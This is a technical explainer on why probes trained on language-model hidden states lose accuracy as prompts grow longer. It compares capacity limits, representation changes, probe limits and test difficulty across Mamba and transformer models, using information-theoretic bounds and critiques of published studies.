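# Why probes lose accuracy on long inputs: capacity limits and unstable representations in sequence models

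## Probes, long inputs and the drop in accuracy

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a neural network's internal activations to find out what those activations reveal about the input. Training updates only the probe. Researchers have used probes on language models to look for grammar, meaning, the truth of a statement and, more recently, where the answer to a question appears in a long prompt.

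Probes that predict where an answer is in the prompt tend to lose accuracy as the prompt grows. One explanation is that the model cannot retain that much information. Another is that the model still has the information but represents it less consistently, so a simple classifier can no longer detect it reliably. The two explanations are hard to tell apart because a probe's score depends on the model, the probe and the test.

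### Hidden states and linear probes

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, each of which computes an update and adds it to the vector. A token's vector after a given layer is called a hidden state. The model Mamba-2.8B has 64 layers, so an input of 1,000 tokens produces 64,000 hidden states. The model uses the last token's hidden state after the final layer to predict the next token.

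A linear probe takes one hidden state $h$ and gives a probability to each possible label:

$$\hat{y} = \mathrm{softmax}(Wh + b)$$

Here $W$ is a matrix with one row of weights per label, $b$ adds an offset to each label's score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, proposed the method for image classifiers and compared probes to thermometers at many points in a network. They blocked the probe's training signal from flowing back into the network so that training the probe would not change it.

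Training means choosing $W$ and $b$ to make the cross-entropy loss small:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \log \hat{y}_{i,c_i}$$

There are $M$ training examples, and $\hat{y}_{i,c_i}$ is the probability that the probe gives to the correct label $c_i$ of example $i$. The loss on an example is 0.22 if the probe gives the correct label a probability of 0.8, and 2.30 if it gives it 0.1. For a linear probe, minimizing the loss is a convex problem, so the search for good weights cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum. Probing accuracy is the share of examples outside the training set for which the probe's top label is correct.

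Probing accuracy measures how usable a layer's information is to the probe, not how much information the layer contains. Alain and Bengio compare a photograph of a lion with a printout of the image file as hexadecimal code. The code contains more information, but only the photograph is useful to someone near the lion. In their experiment on handwritten digits, the probes' test error fell from 8% to 2% across the layers of an untrained network with random weights. Random layers cannot add information about which digit is in the picture, so they only rearranged the existing information into a form that a linear classifier could use.

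In a language model, a whole layer cannot contain more information about the input than the layer below it, but a single token's hidden state can contain more than it did one layer below, because layers move information between tokens. The accuracy of a probe on one token therefore depends both on what information has reached that token by that layer and on how it is represented.

### Two retrieval tests

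To study long inputs this way, researchers need a fact that they know and whose place in the prompt they can move. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Lost in the Middle*, built two tests with that property. In key-value retrieval the prompt contains a list of random identifiers in pairs, and the model must return the partner of one of them. With the identifiers cut to four characters, a prompt looks like this:

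```
Find the value that belongs to the key below.
{"7f66": "2a1d", "9f4a": "703a", "f4eb": "d733"}
Key: "9f4a"
Value:
```

The model should produce 703a, while the probe's label is the pair's position in the list, here 2. Liu and colleagues chose random identifiers to remove as much natural language as possible, since a model may respond differently to different wording.

Multi-document question answering keeps the language. The questions are real Google queries, the documents are Wikipedia passages of at most 100 tokens, and exactly one passage contains the answer. The others are distractors, which a retrieval system picks for their relevance to the question, so they tend to look plausible. In outline:

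```
Answer the question from these documents.
Document 1 (Asian Americans in science and technology): ...
Document 2 (List of Nobel laureates in Physics): ...
Document 3 (Scientist): ...
Question: who got the first nobel prize in physics
Answer:
```

The answer is Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen, and the probe's label is again 2. In both tests, the experimenter lengthens the prompt with distractors that don't change the correct answer.

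Liu and colleagues looked only at the answers that models generated. Most of the models they tested, all from 2023, did best when the relevant item was near the beginning or end of the prompt. GPT-3.5-Turbo could do worse with the right document in the middle of 20 or 30 than with no documents at all.

In *Insights into LLM Long-Context Failures*, Lu, Gao and colleagues (2024) adapted the tests for probing. They placed the relevant item at eleven positions in prompts of 100 pairs or 30 documents and collected 110,000 prompts for each task. For every layer, they trained a separate linear probe to predict from the last token's hidden state which of the eleven positions held the item. On key-value retrieval, there was always a layer where the probe was almost perfect, even on prompts the model answered wrongly, a pattern they called "know but don't tell". The comparison slightly favors the probe,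 since picking one of eleven positions is easier than copying a long random string, and Lu and colleagues concede that locating an answer and stating it are distinct abilities. Still, a wrong answer is clearly poor evidence that the location is missing from the model's hidden states.

The probe uses the last token because these models process text from left to right and the query comes at the end of the prompt. Until the query arrives, nothing marks one pair as the target, so no earlier hidden state can contain the label. The last token comes after both the material and the query, and the model starts its answer from there.

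### How the past reaches the last token

In a transformer, the dominant design for language models, the last token gets at the past through attention. Each layer computes three vectors from every token's hidden state: a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. (These keys and values have nothing to do with the random pairs in the retrieval test.) For the token at position $t$, the layer compares its query with the key of every token up to that point and takes a weighted sum of the values:

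$$\sum_{j \le t} P_{t,j}\, v_j, \qquad P_{t,j} = \mathrm{softmax}_{j \le t}\left(\frac{q_t \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{p}}\right)$$

where $p$ is the length of the key vectors. A good match gets a large weight, however far back the token lies. So as not to compute the past again at every step, the model stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens in a key-value cache, which grows with every token.

State-space models (SSMs) do without the cache. The best-known example is Mamba, which Gu and Dao (2023), in *Mamba*, introduced. Each layer has a recurrent state $s$ of fixed size, which it updates once per token and then reads:

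$$s_t = \bar{A}_t\, s_{t-1} + \bar{B}_t\, x_t, \qquad y_t = C_t\, s_t$$

The input $x_t$ comes from the current token, $\bar{A}_t$ sets how much of the old state survives, $\bar{B}_t$ sets what the layer writes, and $C_t$ sets what it reads out. If $\bar{A}_t$ were 0.99 at every step, a token's contribution would shrink to about 5% of its original size after 300 further tokens, and to practically nothing after 4,000. Mamba improved on earlier SSMs by making $\bar{A}_t$, $\bar{B}_t$ and $C_t$ depend on the current token, so that a layer can leave the state almost unchanged when it reads filler. That helps less in key-value retrieval, where there is hardly any filler. Any pair may be the target, so the layer has to write them all before the query arrives, whereas a transformer still has every pair in its cache at that point.

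Gu and Dao explain the trade-off between attention and recurrent models in terms of compression. Attention is both effective and inefficient because it does not compress the context, while a recurrent model is efficient but only as effective as its compression. Researchers often use "SSM" to include related linear recurrences, such as RWKV-7 and DeltaNet, which have the same trade-off.

Hybrids combine recurrent layers with attention, so they have both a recurrent state and a cache. *Key, Value, Compress* (2025), a survey of methods for shrinking the cache, reports that hybrids outperform plain Mamba models on tasks that depend on context and memory. In the comparison in *A Self-Pruning Transformer* (2026), a Mamba model stores 20MB whatever the length of the input, and a hybrid stores 17.5MB plus 5KB for each token. The hybrid therefore stores 19MB after 300 tokens, the same as the Mamba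 model after 500, and 37.5MB after 4,000. A fixed state is not necessarily small, and on short inputs it can be larger than a transformer's cache. If a recurrent model does run out of room, the problem should appear as the input grows.

The probes in these experiments read the hidden state, which is different from the recurrent state. In Mamba-2, Mamba's successor, the recurrent state by default contains 128 numbers for each channel of a layer's input, and the reading step condenses them into one number per channel before they reach the hidden state. The recurrent state can therefore contain information that is missing from the vector the probe reads. Similarly, a transformer's cache may contain every pair in the list, but the last token's hidden state has a fixed width and receives only what attention has brought to it.

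### The drop, and four ways to explain it

*Contextual Representation Flow Across Depth in State-Space and Transformer Architectures* (Hoang, Do and colleagues, 2025) extended the design of Lu and colleagues to SSMs and varied the prompt length. A probe on the final layer of Mamba-2.8B found the right position 93.0% of the time on inputs of 300 tokens, averaged over the two tests, and 36.7% of the time on inputs of 4,000 tokens.

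For a model with a fixed-size state, it is natural to suspect a limit of capacity, but the larger transformers in the same experiment also lost accuracy between 300 and 2,000 tokens, and they have a cache that grows. At least four things could produce such a fall:

- The model did not retain the information, so that by the end of the prompt nothing inside it settles where the answer was.
- The model retained the information but changed how it encodes it, whether across depth, along the sequence or between short and long inputs.
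- The information is present in the model, but the probe cannot read it at that layer or that token.
- The test itself became harder, because a longer prompt contains more candidates to tell apart.

These explanations are compatible, and more than one may apply to the same model. There are already reasons to take the less obvious ones seriously. When Lu and colleagues probed Gemma-7B, a transformer from Google, on prompts with the relevant document in the middle, accuracy dropped suddenly partway through the layers and recovered a few layers later. Later layers receive the prompt only through earlier ones, so the model must have kept the information throughout, in a form or at a token that the probe did not reach. The test may also get harder as prompts grow. If the passages run to their full 100 tokens, a 300-token prompt has room for about three documents and a 4,000-token prompt for about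 forty, so some loss of accuracy would be unsurprising even if the model lost no information.

A change of encoding is harder to identify because its effect depends on the length of the prompts used to train the probe. If the model represents position differently in long prompts, a probe trained on short prompts will fail on them, but a probe trained on long prompts can learn the new encoding if it is still linear and consistent across long prompts.

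The right remedy depends on which explanation is correct. If the model has lost the information, no probe can recover it, and the model has to change, whether by enlarging its state, adding some attention layers, or training it to retain more. If the encoding differs between short and long inputs, it may be enough to train the probe on inputs of the length at which it will be used. If the information is present but the probe can't read it, one can move the probe to another layer, give it more than one token to read, or replace the linear classifier with a more flexible one. If the test gets harder on longer inputs, the comparison should be fixed first, by keeping the number of candidates the same at every length. Enlarging a model's recurrent state takes another training run, and the drop may remain if the problem was in the probe.

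## What a lower probe score says about lost information

In the 2025 version of their paper, Hoang and colleagues attributed the fall in probing accuracy on long inputs to a capacity limit. That explanation relies on the assumption that a less accurate probe means less information in the model. The assumption is hard to check in their experiment because they lengthened the prompts by adding key-value pairs or documents, and every added item was also another possible answer.

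### Accuracy and the number of candidates

When $C$ positions are equally likely, a random guess is right $1/C$ of the time, which is 20% for five positions and 2% for fifty. A common correction for chance rescales the accuracy $a$ so that guessing scores 0 and a perfect probe scores 1:

$$\frac{a - 1/C}{1 - 1/C}$$

Correcting accuracy for chance ignores the fact that naming one position out of fifty takes more information than naming one out of five. A probe that is right 93% of the time among five positions gets a corrected score of 0.91, while one that is right 50% of the time among fifty gets 0.49 and looks far worse.

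Mutual information takes it into account. It is the amount by which knowing the hidden state $h$ reduces the uncertainty about the label $Y$:

$$I(Y;h) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid h)$$

$H(Y)$ is the uncertainty about $Y$ before $h$ is known, and $H(Y \mid h)$ is the uncertainty that remains afterward. Both are measured in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If $Y$ is one of $C$ equally likely positions, $H(Y)$ is $\log_2 C$, which is 2.3 bits for five positions and 5.6 bits for fifty.

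It is impractical to compute $I$ exactly for a vector of thousands of numbers, but the probe's error rate $e$ sets a minimum. Suppose someone knows only the probe's guess and wants the true position. They first have to learn whether the guess is right, which takes at most $H(e) = -e\log_2 e - (1-e)\log_2(1-e)$ bits on average. In the fraction $e$ of cases where it is wrong, they also have to learn which of the other $C-1$ positions is correct, which takes at most $\log_2(C-1)$ bits. The uncertainty that remains after the guess cannot be larger than these two amounts together. Since the probe computes its guess from $h$ alone, $h$ contains at least as much information about the position as the guess does. The result is Fano's inequality:

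$$I \ge \log_2 C - H(e) - e\log_2(C-1)$$

For the probe with 93% accuracy among five positions, the minimum information is 2.32 − 0.37 − 0.14, or about 1.8 bits. For the probe with 50% accuracy among fifty positions, it is 5.64 − 1 − 2.81, also about 1.8 bits. At 36.7% accuracy among fifty positions, the minimum is about 1.1 bits.

These position counts are illustrative, because Hoang and colleagues do not give the number of candidates at each length. The 93.0% and 36.7% for Mamba-2.8B also combine two tests with very different results. The table below separates the tests and assumes candidate counts that roughly fit the prompt lengths. The last column is $\log_2 C$, the most information about the position that any hidden state could contain.

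| Test | Tokens | Accuracy | Assumed candidates | Minimum information (bits) | Maximum information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key-value retrieval | 300 | 88.5% | 5 | 1.6 | 2.3 |
| Key-value retrieval | 4,000 | 58.7% | 50 | 2.3 | 5.6 |
| Multi-document question answering | 300 | 97.5% | 3 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| Multi-document question answering | 4,000 | 14.6% | 40 | 0.2 | 5.3 |

On key-value retrieval, the guaranteed information rises while accuracy falls by 30 percentage points. This result does not depend much on the exact number of key-value pairs. If the short prompts had five pairs, 20 pairs in the long prompts would be enough to keep the guarantee from falling, and the long prompts had more than thirteen times as many tokens as the short ones. The drop in accuracy is therefore not evidence that the final hidden state contains less information about the position.

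On the document test, the number of candidates cannot explain so large a drop. An accuracy of 14.6% would guarantee 1.4 bits only if the prompt contained more than 12,000 documents. But 0.2 bits is a minimum, and the true amount could be much higher. With three documents, the hidden state can contain at most 1.6 bits about the position, so it could still contain more on the long prompts than on the short ones.

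Fano's inequality can be very cautious because it considers only whether the probe's top guess was right. The probe's probabilities are often more informative. If $\mathcal{L}$ is its average cross-entropy loss on new examples, then

$$I \ge \log_2 C - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\ln 2}$$

where dividing by $\ln 2$ converts the loss to bits. Imagine a probe on a list of fifty pairs that always gives half of its probability to the correct pair and half to a neighboring one. If it breaks ties at random, it is right half the time, and Fano's inequality guarantees 1.8 bits. Its loss is one bit per example, so the second formula guarantees 4.6. The probe has narrowed fifty positions down to two, which the accuracy score hides. A comparison between lengths should therefore report the loss as well as the accuracy.

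### Length and the number of items

In the 2025 design, the numbers of tokens, prompt items and labels all grew together. Lu and colleagues avoided part of the problem by using eleven positions in a list of 100 pairs, which fixes the chance level at 9.1%. But adding more pairs to such a list would still give the target more competitors.

Filler is text that contains no possible answer. It makes a prompt longer without adding items, so it can separate the effect of length from the effect of the number of items. An experiment could compare 20 pairs in 1,000 tokens, the same 20 pairs spread through 4,000 tokens, and 80 pairs in 4,000 tokens. The probe would always predict which tenth of the list contained the target, so the number of labels would stay at ten. A drop in accuracy from the first prompt to the second would be an effect of length, and a further drop from the second to the third would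 be an effect of the additional pairs.

The closest existing experiments score models' answers instead of their hidden states. In *Instruction Capacity*, Kutomanov (2026) gave GPT-4o mini texts made of random nouns and rules for replacing certain words, such as "lake" with "stone". A program checked every replacement. When the text had eight distinct words and eight rules, so that every word needed replacing, the model got about half of the replacements right. It got nearly all of them right when the same number of rules applied to a text with 64 distinct words, although that text was longer. Kutomanov estimates that the model can follow 37 or 38 rules with 95% accuracy, but only 18 or 19 if the rules cover every word in the text.

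Length had an effect of its own in longer texts. Kutomanov fitted a statistical model to separate the effect of length from the effects of the number of rules and the share of words to replace. Near the start of the answer, the log odds of a correct replacement stayed at about 14 for texts of 41 to 320 words and fell to 6.5 for texts of 5,121 to 10,240 words. The scale's zero point is arbitrary, so only the difference is meaningful. These results come from one small model, but they show that a longer input can be easier or harder depending on what the extra text contains.

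Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, kept the input length constant and varied the number of values the model had to report. Their prompts are streams of updates in which each of 46 keys, such as "tools" or "landform", receives a new value 125 or 350 times. The model must give the last value of each requested key. As the number of requested keys rose from 1 to 46, accuracy fell in all the models tested. Llama 4 Maverick dropped from nearly 100% with two keys to below 5% with 46. Accuracy fell almost as much in another version, where the stream contained only the requested keys and so grew longer as their number increased. When the model had to report only a few keys, leaving out the others made little difference to accuracy, even though this removed most of the text.

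Wang and Sun's experiment differs from a probing test in two ways. First, it varies how many items the model must report while keeping the number of candidates in the stream fixed, so reporting more items also requires a longer answer. Second, the prompt names the requested keys before the stream begins, so a model could ignore the others as it reads. A model can't do this in key-value retrieval, where the query comes last.

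Wang and Sun also increased the number of updates per key from 3 to 400, which raises the input length and the number of competing values together. Accuracy fell again. With few updates, a wrong answer was usually an earlier value of the same key, often from just before the correct one, which suggests that the models retrieved the right kind of item but mixed it up with a similar one. With many updates, they increasingly gave values that had never appeared in the prompt, which is harder to explain as a mix-up between candidates.

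Filler can lower accuracy too. In a review of earlier tests, Kutomanov describes NoLiMa, in which models answer a question using a relevant sentence hidden among passages from books. The question and the sentence share no keywords. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 99.3% on short inputs to 69.7% at 32,000 tokens, and 11 of the 13 models lost more than half of their short-input accuracy. In RULER, where models search for inserted facts, almost all of the 17 models found a single fact without error. The difference suggests that filler lowers accuracy more when the match between question and answer is harder to recognize.

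### Controls for a comparison between lengths

The 2025 version of Hoang and colleagues' paper reports none of the controls described here. The 2026 revision adds a fixed set of labels, a test with shuffled labels, and data splits that keep related prompts together. But each test in its probing experiment uses only one number of items, so the revision does not show whether the original drop between lengths would remain under these controls.

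The revision fixes the labels at 11 positions among 35 pairs and 7 positions among 13 documents. Fixing the labels keeps both the chance level and the number of weights in the probe constant. A linear probe with fifty labels has ten times as many weights to learn as one with five, and only a tenth as many examples of each label if the number of training prompts stays the same. Accuracy can then fall because the probe has too little data, even if the hidden states are just as informative.

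To check the chance level, a researcher can randomly reassign the labels among the prompts and train a new probe, which should do no better than guessing. In the revision, probes trained on shuffled labels scored between 9.3% and 9.9% on key-value retrieval, where chance is 9.1%, and between 14.6% and 15.1% on the document test, where chance is 14.3%. The small excess is expected because each figure comes from the layer where the probe did best. A study of length would need this check at every length, particularly if the number of labels or training examples changes.

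Related prompts can inflate a probe's score. The revision's document test has 18,872 prompts but only 337 source questions, with eight prompts for each question at each position. If a random split put some of those eight in the training set and the rest in the test set, the probe could score well by recognizing near-copies. Keeping all prompts from a question in the same set prevents this, but a test set with a fifth of the questions would contain only about 67. Comparisons between lengths should use the same questions at every length, so that differences between questions are not mistaken for an effect of length.

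A probe may also learn the task itself instead of extracting information already present in the model's representations. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a test for this. In their control task, each word gets a random label and keeps it wherever it appears, so a probe can do well only by memorizing which label goes with which word. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. When they probed ELMo, an early language model, for parts of speech, the first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than the second, but probes on the second layer were substantially more selective.

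For retrieval, a researcher could give each question a random but fixed position as its control label and use the same questions in training and testing. Keeping training and test questions separate already removes most of the benefit of memorizing them, so this control would matter most for flexible probes or for experiments without that separation. If selectivity changed with input length, the probe's ability to memorize could explain part of the change in accuracy.

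Accuracy also says nothing about how many examples the probe needed. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, include this by treating probing as a problem of sending data. Two people both have the hidden states, but only the sender has the labels. The sender transmits the first $t_1$ labels without any help from a probe, at $\log_2 C$ bits each. Both people train the same probe on those labels, use its predictions to encode the next block more cheaply, then retrain it on everything sent so far. With blocks ending at $t_1, t_2, \ldots, t_S$, the total cost is

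$$L = t_1 \log_2 C - \sum_{i=1}^{S-1}\ \sum_{j=t_i+1}^{t_{i+1}} \log_2 p_i(y_j \mid h_j)$$

where $p_i$ is the probability given by the probe trained on the first $t_i$ labels. A probe that learns quickly produces a short code. Two probes may reach the same accuracy with all the data, yet the one that needed more examples has a longer code. This would help to separate information that has disappeared from information that is still there but takes more examples to find. Since $\log_2 C$ is larger when there are more labels, a fair comparison needs either the same labels at each length or the number of bits saved per label.

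### Why a failed linear probe does not prove absence

Both versions of Hoang and colleagues' paper use only linear probes. As the revision points out, the differences between a linear probe's scores for $K$ positions depend on at most $K-1$ directions in the hidden state. A probe for eleven positions therefore uses at most ten directions of a vector that may have thousands of dimensions, and it can only compute weighted sums of the values along those directions.

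A linear probe can do no better than chance even when the hidden state fully determines the answer. Suppose two numbers in the hidden state, $u$ and $v$, are each either 1 or −1, and all four combinations are equally common. The target is in the first half of the prompt when the signs match and in the second half when they differ. The hidden state therefore contains one full bit about the answer, but neither $u$ nor $v$ gives any information about it alone. The weights that minimize a linear probe's loss are all zero, so its accuracy is 50%. At that accuracy, Fano's inequality gives a lower bound of zero bits on the information in the hidden state. A small neural network could learn to compare the signs and be right every time.

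Tests of whether the model has lost information should include nonlinear probes. If a nonlinear probe works on new prompts, the hidden state it reads still contains the information, even if the probe needs a lot of computation to extract it. A linear probe is better for testing whether the model has made the information easy to use, because a nonlinear probe might do work that the model has not done. The distinction between keeping information and making it easy to use matters even more when a probe can read every token's hidden state. Such a probe might match the query to the right pair itself, which would show that the model had kept the prompt but not that it had located the answer.

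Flexible probes can also fail when the information is present, because they may need more training data or the information may be somewhere they do not read. If increasingly flexible probes all fail with plenty of data, it is more likely that the information is lost, but probe accuracy only sets a minimum on how much information is there. To show that the information is gone, researchers need a reason why no probe could recover it. For example, prompts with different answers might leave the model in the same internal state, or its memory might be too small to distinguish all the possible prompts.

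## Three meanings of a capacity limit

"Capacity limit" can refer to the size of a model's memory, how much of the input a trained model stores there, or how much of the stored information reaches the token the probe reads. A model may have enough memory for the input but not store it, or may store it without passing it to that token.

### The size of the memory

A model with a fixed-size state cannot copy texts of unlimited length. Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Repeat After Me*, derived a bound on copying from a counting argument. Suppose a model reads a random string of $n$ tokens from a vocabulary of $V$ and then has to reproduce it. There are $V^n$ possible strings. A state of $B$ bits has at most $2^B$ different values, and the model's output depends only on the state it has reached at the end of the string. It can therefore produce at most $2^B$ different copies.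 If all strings are equally likely,

$$P(\text{exact copy}) \le \frac{2^B}{V^n}$$

When the string takes one bit more than the state can hold, the model fails at least half the time, and every further bit halves the best possible success rate. Training cannot change this. A transformer avoids the bound because its cache grows with the string.

The retrieval tests require far fewer bits than Mamba-2.8B's state can hold. Each of the model's 64 layers has 5,120 channels with 16 state numbers each, or 81,920 numbers. At 16 bits per number, that is 1.3 million bits per layer. The 35 key-value pairs in the 2026 revision of Hoang and colleagues' paper consist of 70 identifiers of 128 bits each, or 8,960 bits, which is less than 1% of one layer's state. For the document test, 16 bits are enough to specify any of the roughly 50,000 tokens in Mamba's vocabulary, so 64,000 bits are enough for any text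 of 4,000 tokens. That is less than 5% of one layer's state.

Finding a pair takes much less memory than copying the list, since the model only needs enough of each key to distinguish it from the others. If it kept the first four characters of each of the 35 keys, in order, it would use 560 bits. The chance that another key in the list began with the same four characters as the target would be about 1 in 1,900.

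Zhou (2026), in *The Impossibility Triangle of Long-Context Modeling*, gives a similar bound for retrieval. The model reads $n$ keys with random values, each drawn from $V$ possibilities, and must return the value of any key with an error rate of at most $\varepsilon$. By Fano's inequality, the state needs at least $(1-\varepsilon)\log_2 V - 1$ bits of information about each value. The values are independent, so these amounts add up, and the total cannot exceed the size of the state:

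$$n \le \frac{B}{(1-\varepsilon)\log_2 V - 1}$$

By this formula, a single layer of Mamba-2.8B could hold up to about 11,500 pairs with 128-bit values at 90% accuracy. A 4,000-token prompt contains around 50 pairs.

Zhou's example is a tiny two-layer model with a vocabulary of 32 symbols. Its limit is 18,724 pairs, which Zhou concedes is far more than such models recall in practice. The test itself allows at most 32 pairs per prompt, because the keys must be distinct and come from the same 32 symbols.

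These bounds assume that a model can use every bit of its state for the list. No real model does, because it also needs the state to predict ordinary text. But the margin is so large that state size is very unlikely to explain the drop in probing accuracy. Mamba2-2.7B has a state eight times as large as Mamba-2.8B's but was less accurate on both tests at 4,000 tokens.

### How quickly a token's influence fades

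A recurrent layer can have plenty of room for a token and still lose it, because the layer scales down its old state as it reads new tokens. In Mamba-2, the input at position $j$ has the following weight in what the layer reads from its state at position $t$:

$$T_{t,j} = \Delta_j\,(c_t \cdot b_j)\prod_{u=j+1}^{t} a_u$$

As in the original Mamba, $b_j$ controls writing and $c_t$ controls reading. $\Delta_j$ scales the write, and each $a_u$, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of the old state that remains after step $u$. If every $a_u$ is at most some $a_{\max} < 1$, their product is at most $a_{\max}^{\,t-j}$, so the token's influence falls at least exponentially with distance. Peihao Wang and colleagues (2025) proved exponential decay for SSMs in *Understanding and Mitigating Bottlenecks of State Space Models* and described it as a recency bias.

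Exponential decay can be fast or slow, however, and small differences in the fraction matter a great deal over thousands of tokens:

| Fraction that survives each step | Left after 300 tokens | Left after 4,000 tokens | Tokens until half is left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 5% | practically nothing | 69 |
| 0.999 | 74% | 2% | 693 |
| 0.9999 | 97% | 67% | 6,931 |

The theorem is compatible with every row of the table, so it does not show that Mamba has lost the start of a 4,000-token prompt. A researcher could check whether it has by multiplying the actual fractions between the target pair and the last token, separately for each part of the state because different parts can fade at different rates.

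Even a very small contribution may be recoverable, because floating-point numbers keep roughly the same number of significant digits as they shrink. If the layer wrote nothing else, a later computation could scale the old contribution back up. But when the layer adds new tokens on top of it, rounding can erase it. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, a number has eight significant binary digits, so anything smaller than about 1/256 of the total tends to disappear. If the layer keeps a fraction of 0.99 at each step, a contribution that starts as large as the total would shrink to that size after about 550 steps. With 32-bit numbers, it would take about 1,650 steps to reach the rounding limit. Key-value retrieval is a hard case because it has almost no filler, so nearly every token adds new content.

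### Why a forgetful model can look steady

The fading of old tokens also makes a recurrent layer's output steadier. Suppose that every update shrinks the old state by a factor of $\rho < 1$ or smaller, a property called contraction. Suppose also that no token adds more than $b$ to the state and that reading multiplies the state's size by at most $c$. The output then has a maximum size:

$$\|y_t\| \le cb\,(1 + \rho + \rho^2 + \cdots) = \frac{cb}{1-\rho}$$

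A token that the layer read $k$ steps ago contributes at most $cb\rho^k$ to the output. With $\rho = 0.99$, the output can be at most 100 times the maximum contribution of one token, and the 300 most recent tokens account for 95% of that limit. With $\rho = 0.9999$, the limit is 100 times higher, and the 300 most recent tokens account for only 3% of it. Stronger contraction (smaller $\rho$) therefore gives a tighter limit on the output and a shorter memory.

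In the 2025 version of their paper, Hoang and colleagues used contraction to prove that representations change less across layers in SSMs than in transformers (Theorem 5). The contraction assumed in that proof is also sufficient for exponential forgetting. An SSM whose representations change little across layers may therefore have lost early tokens for the same reason, so stability across layers is compatible with either retaining or losing them.

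The theorem is doubtful because, in the one-layer case, its proof sums the transformer's term over all the input tokens but counts Mamba's term for only one. This difference in counting creates part of the gap between the architectures, and that part grows with the length of the input.

To extend the result to many layers, Hoang and colleagues assume that each transformer layer's output is larger on average than that of the corresponding Mamba layer, which is close to what they want to prove. They also use $\rho$ to bound how much differences can grow from one layer to the next. But $\rho$ describes how the recurrent state shrinks from one token to the next within a single layer. Each layer adds its update to the existing hidden state, so differences can grow across layers even while the recurrent state shrinks within each one.

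The final step of the proof compares an upper bound on the total change in a transformer with a smaller upper bound for Mamba. This does not establish which changes more, because the transformer's actual total could still be below Mamba's. The paper's measurements also do not consistently support the claim that Mamba changes less. On inputs of 2,000 tokens, the standard deviation of hidden-state values across layers was almost three times as large in Mamba2-2.7B as in Pythia-2.8B, a transformer.

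Zhou also tries to connect contraction to capacity. Let $L$ be the largest factor by which one update can stretch the distance between two states, known as a Lipschitz constant. Contraction means that $L$ is below one. For a state of $d$ numbers with $b$ bits each, after $T$ tokens, Zhou's bound on the number of pairs is

$$n \le \frac{db + dT\log_2 L}{(1-\varepsilon)\log_2 V - 1}$$

If $L$ is above one, the numerator grows with the length of the input, and Zhou concludes that capacity grows too. This cannot be right for a state of finite precision. For a state that consists of a single 8-bit number, with $L = 2$, the formula gives a capacity of 18 bits after ten updates. That is enough to distinguish 262,144 possibilities, but an 8-bit number has only 256 values. Increasing the distance between two states makes them easier to tell apart but does not increase the number of possible states.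 Zhou's main proof already limits the information in the state to its size in bits, which is $db$ here, so the extra term cannot add capacity.

When $L$ is below one, the formula has the opposite problem. With $L = 0.99$ and 16-bit numbers, the numerator reaches zero after about 1,100 tokens and then turns negative, which would mean that the model could not remember even the token it had just read. But contraction erases the effect of the *initial* state, while the layer keeps writing new tokens. Zhou's comment that a contracting state has a capacity of at most $db$ bits is correct, but it follows from the size of the state alone. Measuring how much a trained model forgets requires examining what its state contains.

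### What a trained state retains

Hossain, Logan and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Mamba's Selective Memory using Auto-Encoders*, tried to reconstruct texts from Mamba's memory. They ran a text through a frozen, pretrained Mamba and took the final recurrent state of its layers, along with the small buffer of recent inputs that Mamba uses for a convolution. They loaded both into a second copy of the model, the decoder, and trained it to reproduce the original text. They trained a separate decoder for each text length, from 4 to 256 tokens. The training text came from the Pile, Mamba's pretraining dataset, with the copyrighted parts removed.

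The reconstructions were scored with ROUGE F1, which measures overlap with the original text on a scale from 0 to 100. The smallest model, with 130 million parameters, scored 98.6 on texts of 4 tokens, 85.0 at 128 tokens and 66.6 at 256. Its reconstructions were far from complete at 256 tokens, even though that much text takes at most 4,096 bits, about 1% of the size of a single layer's state in this model. Larger models generally did better, especially on longer texts.

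The losses varied by type of word and type of text. On news articles, the 130-million-parameter model's reconstructions omitted 50.8% of numbers and 35.8% of the words in names of organizations. The 1.4-billion-parameter model's omitted 22.7% and 12.3%. When a number was wrong, most of its characters were usually wrong, since the median error was two characters in tokens that were typically two or three characters long. At 256 tokens, the small model scored 41.6 on mathematical text and 69.7 on ordinary web text. Tweets in African American Vernacular English also scored lower than matching tweets in Standard American English, 59.7 against 65.3, although the scores were almost equal at 4 tokens.

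Hossain and colleagues connect these patterns to training. In a sample of the Pile, each distinct numerical token appeared 14 times on average, while each distinct determiner, such as "the", appeared about 16,000 times. Determiners had the lowest omission rate. The model also lost more tokens from texts to which it gave a lower probability. If training is the cause, a model with the same architecture could learn to retain more, for instance by being trained to reconstruct earlier text.

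The result most relevant to key-value retrieval comes from sequences of random numbers. At 256 tokens, the small model scored 0.5 on these sequences, compared with 66.5 on ordinary text. Random identifiers are similarly unpredictable, yet a probe on the final layer of Mamba-2.8B still found the position of the right pair 58.7% of the time at 4,000 tokens. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the models differ in size and finding a pair takes much less information than reproducing it.

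The decoder may also cause part of the failure on random numbers. It learned to reconstruct natural text, in which long strings of random numbers are rare, so the state might contain the numbers in a form the decoder never learned to decode. Training a decoder on random numbers would test this. On natural text, the decoder's score can instead overstate what the state contains, because the decoder is itself a language model and can guess many common words without the state. This could account for some of the difference between determiners and numbers.

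Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that their scores could mix decoder errors with lost information, but they consider the effect small because their results agree with earlier work. One reason for caution is that, at 64 and 256 tokens, the 790-million-parameter model produced better reconstructions than the 1.4-billion-parameter model, which has a larger state. Since the decoder's size changes along with the encoder's, and each decoder has its own training run, the scores do not isolate the effect of the state.

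The study is also unclear about whether Mamba made more errors on early or late tokens. The main text reports that Mamba omitted tokens at the beginning up to six times as often as those at the end, in line with the recency bias that Peihao Wang and colleagues described. But the caption of the figure cited as evidence describes more errors at later positions. A decoder that generates text from left to right can make more errors toward the end simply because each mistake affects what follows, so errors by position are a poor measure of what information the state has lost.

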